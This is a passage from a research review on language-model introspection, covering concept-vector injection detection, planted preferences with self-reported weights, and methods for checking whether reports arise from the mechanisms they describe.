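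The training used vectors for 500 concepts, injected about two thirds of the way through each model at the last token of the prompt. In half the detection examples, the correct answer named the injected concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the one injected. The remaining examples had either a random vector or no injection, and the correct answer was that there was nothing to detect. The training also included an equal number of ordinary instructions, which helped the models keep their other abilities.

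On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of the concepts. Before training, it detected 7.9 per cent of injections. Llama 3 8B reached 43.3 per cent. In the main test without injections, no model made a false report in any of its 125 trials.

Success depended on the direction of the injected vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed new vectors by other methods, scaled them to the usual length, and injected them into Gemma 2 9B.

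| Method for making the vector | Cosine similarity to the training method's vector | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

A detector of vector length would have caught all five, so the model must have learned something more specific. It also isn't a general detector of tampering, because it misses vectors of the same length that point in other directions.

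Ferrara's known positive learned to report random directions, while these models learned to ignore them. Both behave correctly by their own training labels, so the words "I detect an injection" describe different events in the two cases.

### How the trained detector works

In Gemma 2 9B, disabling the most important attention heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3 per cent. Fonseca Rivera and Africa instead compared the activations with and without an injection at each layer. Over successive layers, the differences for separate concepts turned towards one shared direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.2 at the layer of injection and 0.75 at the last layer.

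They then fitted a linear map plus a constant to predict the final difference from the injected vector. Adding the predicted difference at the last layer, with no earlier injection, gave a detection probability of 0.503, against 0.502 for a normal injection. Adding the original vector at the last layer instead gave 0.326. For the concept "anger", the predicted difference strongly favoured the word "Yes" and opposed "No". The original model already transformed injected vectors in a similar way, but towards a direction that didn't trigger reports, so fine-tuning seems to have redirected an existing process.

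This mechanism is real and spread over many layers, but it can be described as turning a family of vectors into a push towards "yes". That description does not require a record that the model uses as information about itself. Such a record should also have uses besides the report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested for one such use by steering five models towards wrong answers to factual questions. Training made all five easier to mislead. In Gemma, the share of trials that produced the intended wrong answer rose from 14.1 to 39.6 per cent.

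Damage from the fine-tuning may account for some of this. Gemma's score on school arithmetic problems fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent, so a trained positive isn't always a good stand-in for an ordinary model. Applying the fine-tuned changes at half strength restored the score to 78.1 per cent but cut detection from 95 to 43 per cent. This suggests extending Ferrara's design to include models with the changes applied at partial strength, which would show whether a test registers reports that are right only some of the time. A model that makes no errors can show only that the test registers perfect reports.

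### Planted preferences

Experimenters can also plant something for a model to report without ever training it on reports. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Each character chose between two options, such as flats, that differed on five attributes, and had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher total

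U = Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth has a weight of 80 for floor area and −60 for ceiling height. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.9 scores 72 − 54 = 18, while one with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 6 = 34. He picks the smaller flat with low ceilings. The models saw 50 such choices per character but never the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues estimated how heavily each model weighted each attribute in its new choices, then asked the model to report those weights in a separate conversation.

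| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' failure shows that common sense wasn't enough to guess the weights. The further training also raised the accuracy of reports for characters whose preferences nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature.

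How the models produce these reports is still unknown, since Plunkett and colleagues accept that training a model to choose by certain preference weights may also have given it a disposition to state those weights without introspection. The reports also describe a lasting trait, so they could be accurate without tracking any passing state of the network, as a quine's description of its own network weights can be.

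### Comparing the mechanisms of report and choice

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) investigated whether accurate reports come from the same internal source as the choices they describe. They repeated the planted-preference training on Qwen3-32B and found that choices and reports improved at different times. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained on reports.

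The two versions let an experimenter compare models that choose similarly but differ in how well they describe their choices, which is hard to do otherwise. Atkinson and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to each version and taught it the preferences of one new character. They kept the 32 pairs of adapters that made good choices and showed a clear contrast in their reports.

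To compare the mechanisms behind choices and reports, the researchers turned each adapter up gradually and used gradients to estimate how much each of its components contributed to the output. They did this separately for choices and reports, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. The similarity averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 0.36). An intervention supported this result. When the researchers switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the other, accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

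Where a model stores its preferences seems to affect how accurately it reports them. In the later version, preferences took effect in earlier layers, and a 14-billion-parameter model reported much more accurately when training could change only its first 10 to 20 layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words can use preferences only if they are stored in early enough layers.

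The similarity score separates accurate from inaccurate reporters on average, but it doesn't reliably classify individual ones. Its standard deviation was 0.26 among accurate reporters and 0.10 among inaccurate ones. If the scores were normally distributed within each group, a cut-off of 0.2 would identify about 70 per cent of the accurate reporters and misclassify about 12 per cent of the inaccurate ones as accurate. The accurate reporters were also all adapters on the later version of the model, and the inaccurate ones were all adapters on the earlier version, so some other difference between the versions could explain the gap. Comparing characters within the earlier version rules out that explanation, and there similarity and accuracy correlated only weakly across 100 characters (0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38).

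A deeper problem is that accuracy determined which adapters were labeled good reporters, but the score is supposed to detect whether a report comes from the process it describes. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate adapter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated process. The low score might equally be an error of the test. A high score is also ambiguous, because a choice and a report could both draw on the same stored preferences without the report being about the choice.

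### Trained and compiled positives

Singh and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models from their experiments because training may install a mechanism specific to the task. Ferrara's check can still use a fine-tuned model because it requires only correct reports, but this possibility matters when validating a test for self-representation.

Suppose ten fine-tuned models all report their states perfectly, and a test for monitors flags six of them. The test's sensitivity is 0.6 if all ten models contain a monitor, 1 if only the six flagged models do, and 0 if only the other four do, in which case every flag is false. Perfect reports are compatible with all three cases. With ten compiled reporting networks, the builder knows that each has a monitor, so six flags mean a sensitivity of 0.6 for that kind of wiring.

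| | Compiled reporting network | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that reports are correct | The program | Trials on new cases |
| Evidence about the mechanism | The weights the builder computed | Further probes and interventions |
| Resemblance to ordinary models | Poor | Good, apart from damage done by training |
| Meaning of a negative test result | The test missed the monitor | The test missed a monitor, or there is none |

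A network compiled to represent itself can be used to measure how often a test misses self-representation. But compiled networks are so unusual that the miss rate may not apply to trained ones, as comparisons of circuit-finding methods have shown. A language model trained to report its own states has realistic activations, but whether it represents itself is uncertain. Studying its mechanism, as Fonseca Rivera and Africa did, reduces this uncertainty, but the available methods include the ones that need validating.

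An experimenter could get closer to having both by controlling the mechanism during fine-tuning. They could train a pair of adapters on a language model, using the losses proposed for the semi-synthetic reporting network and its matched negative control. A test that flagged both adapters would be responding to something other than the monitor.
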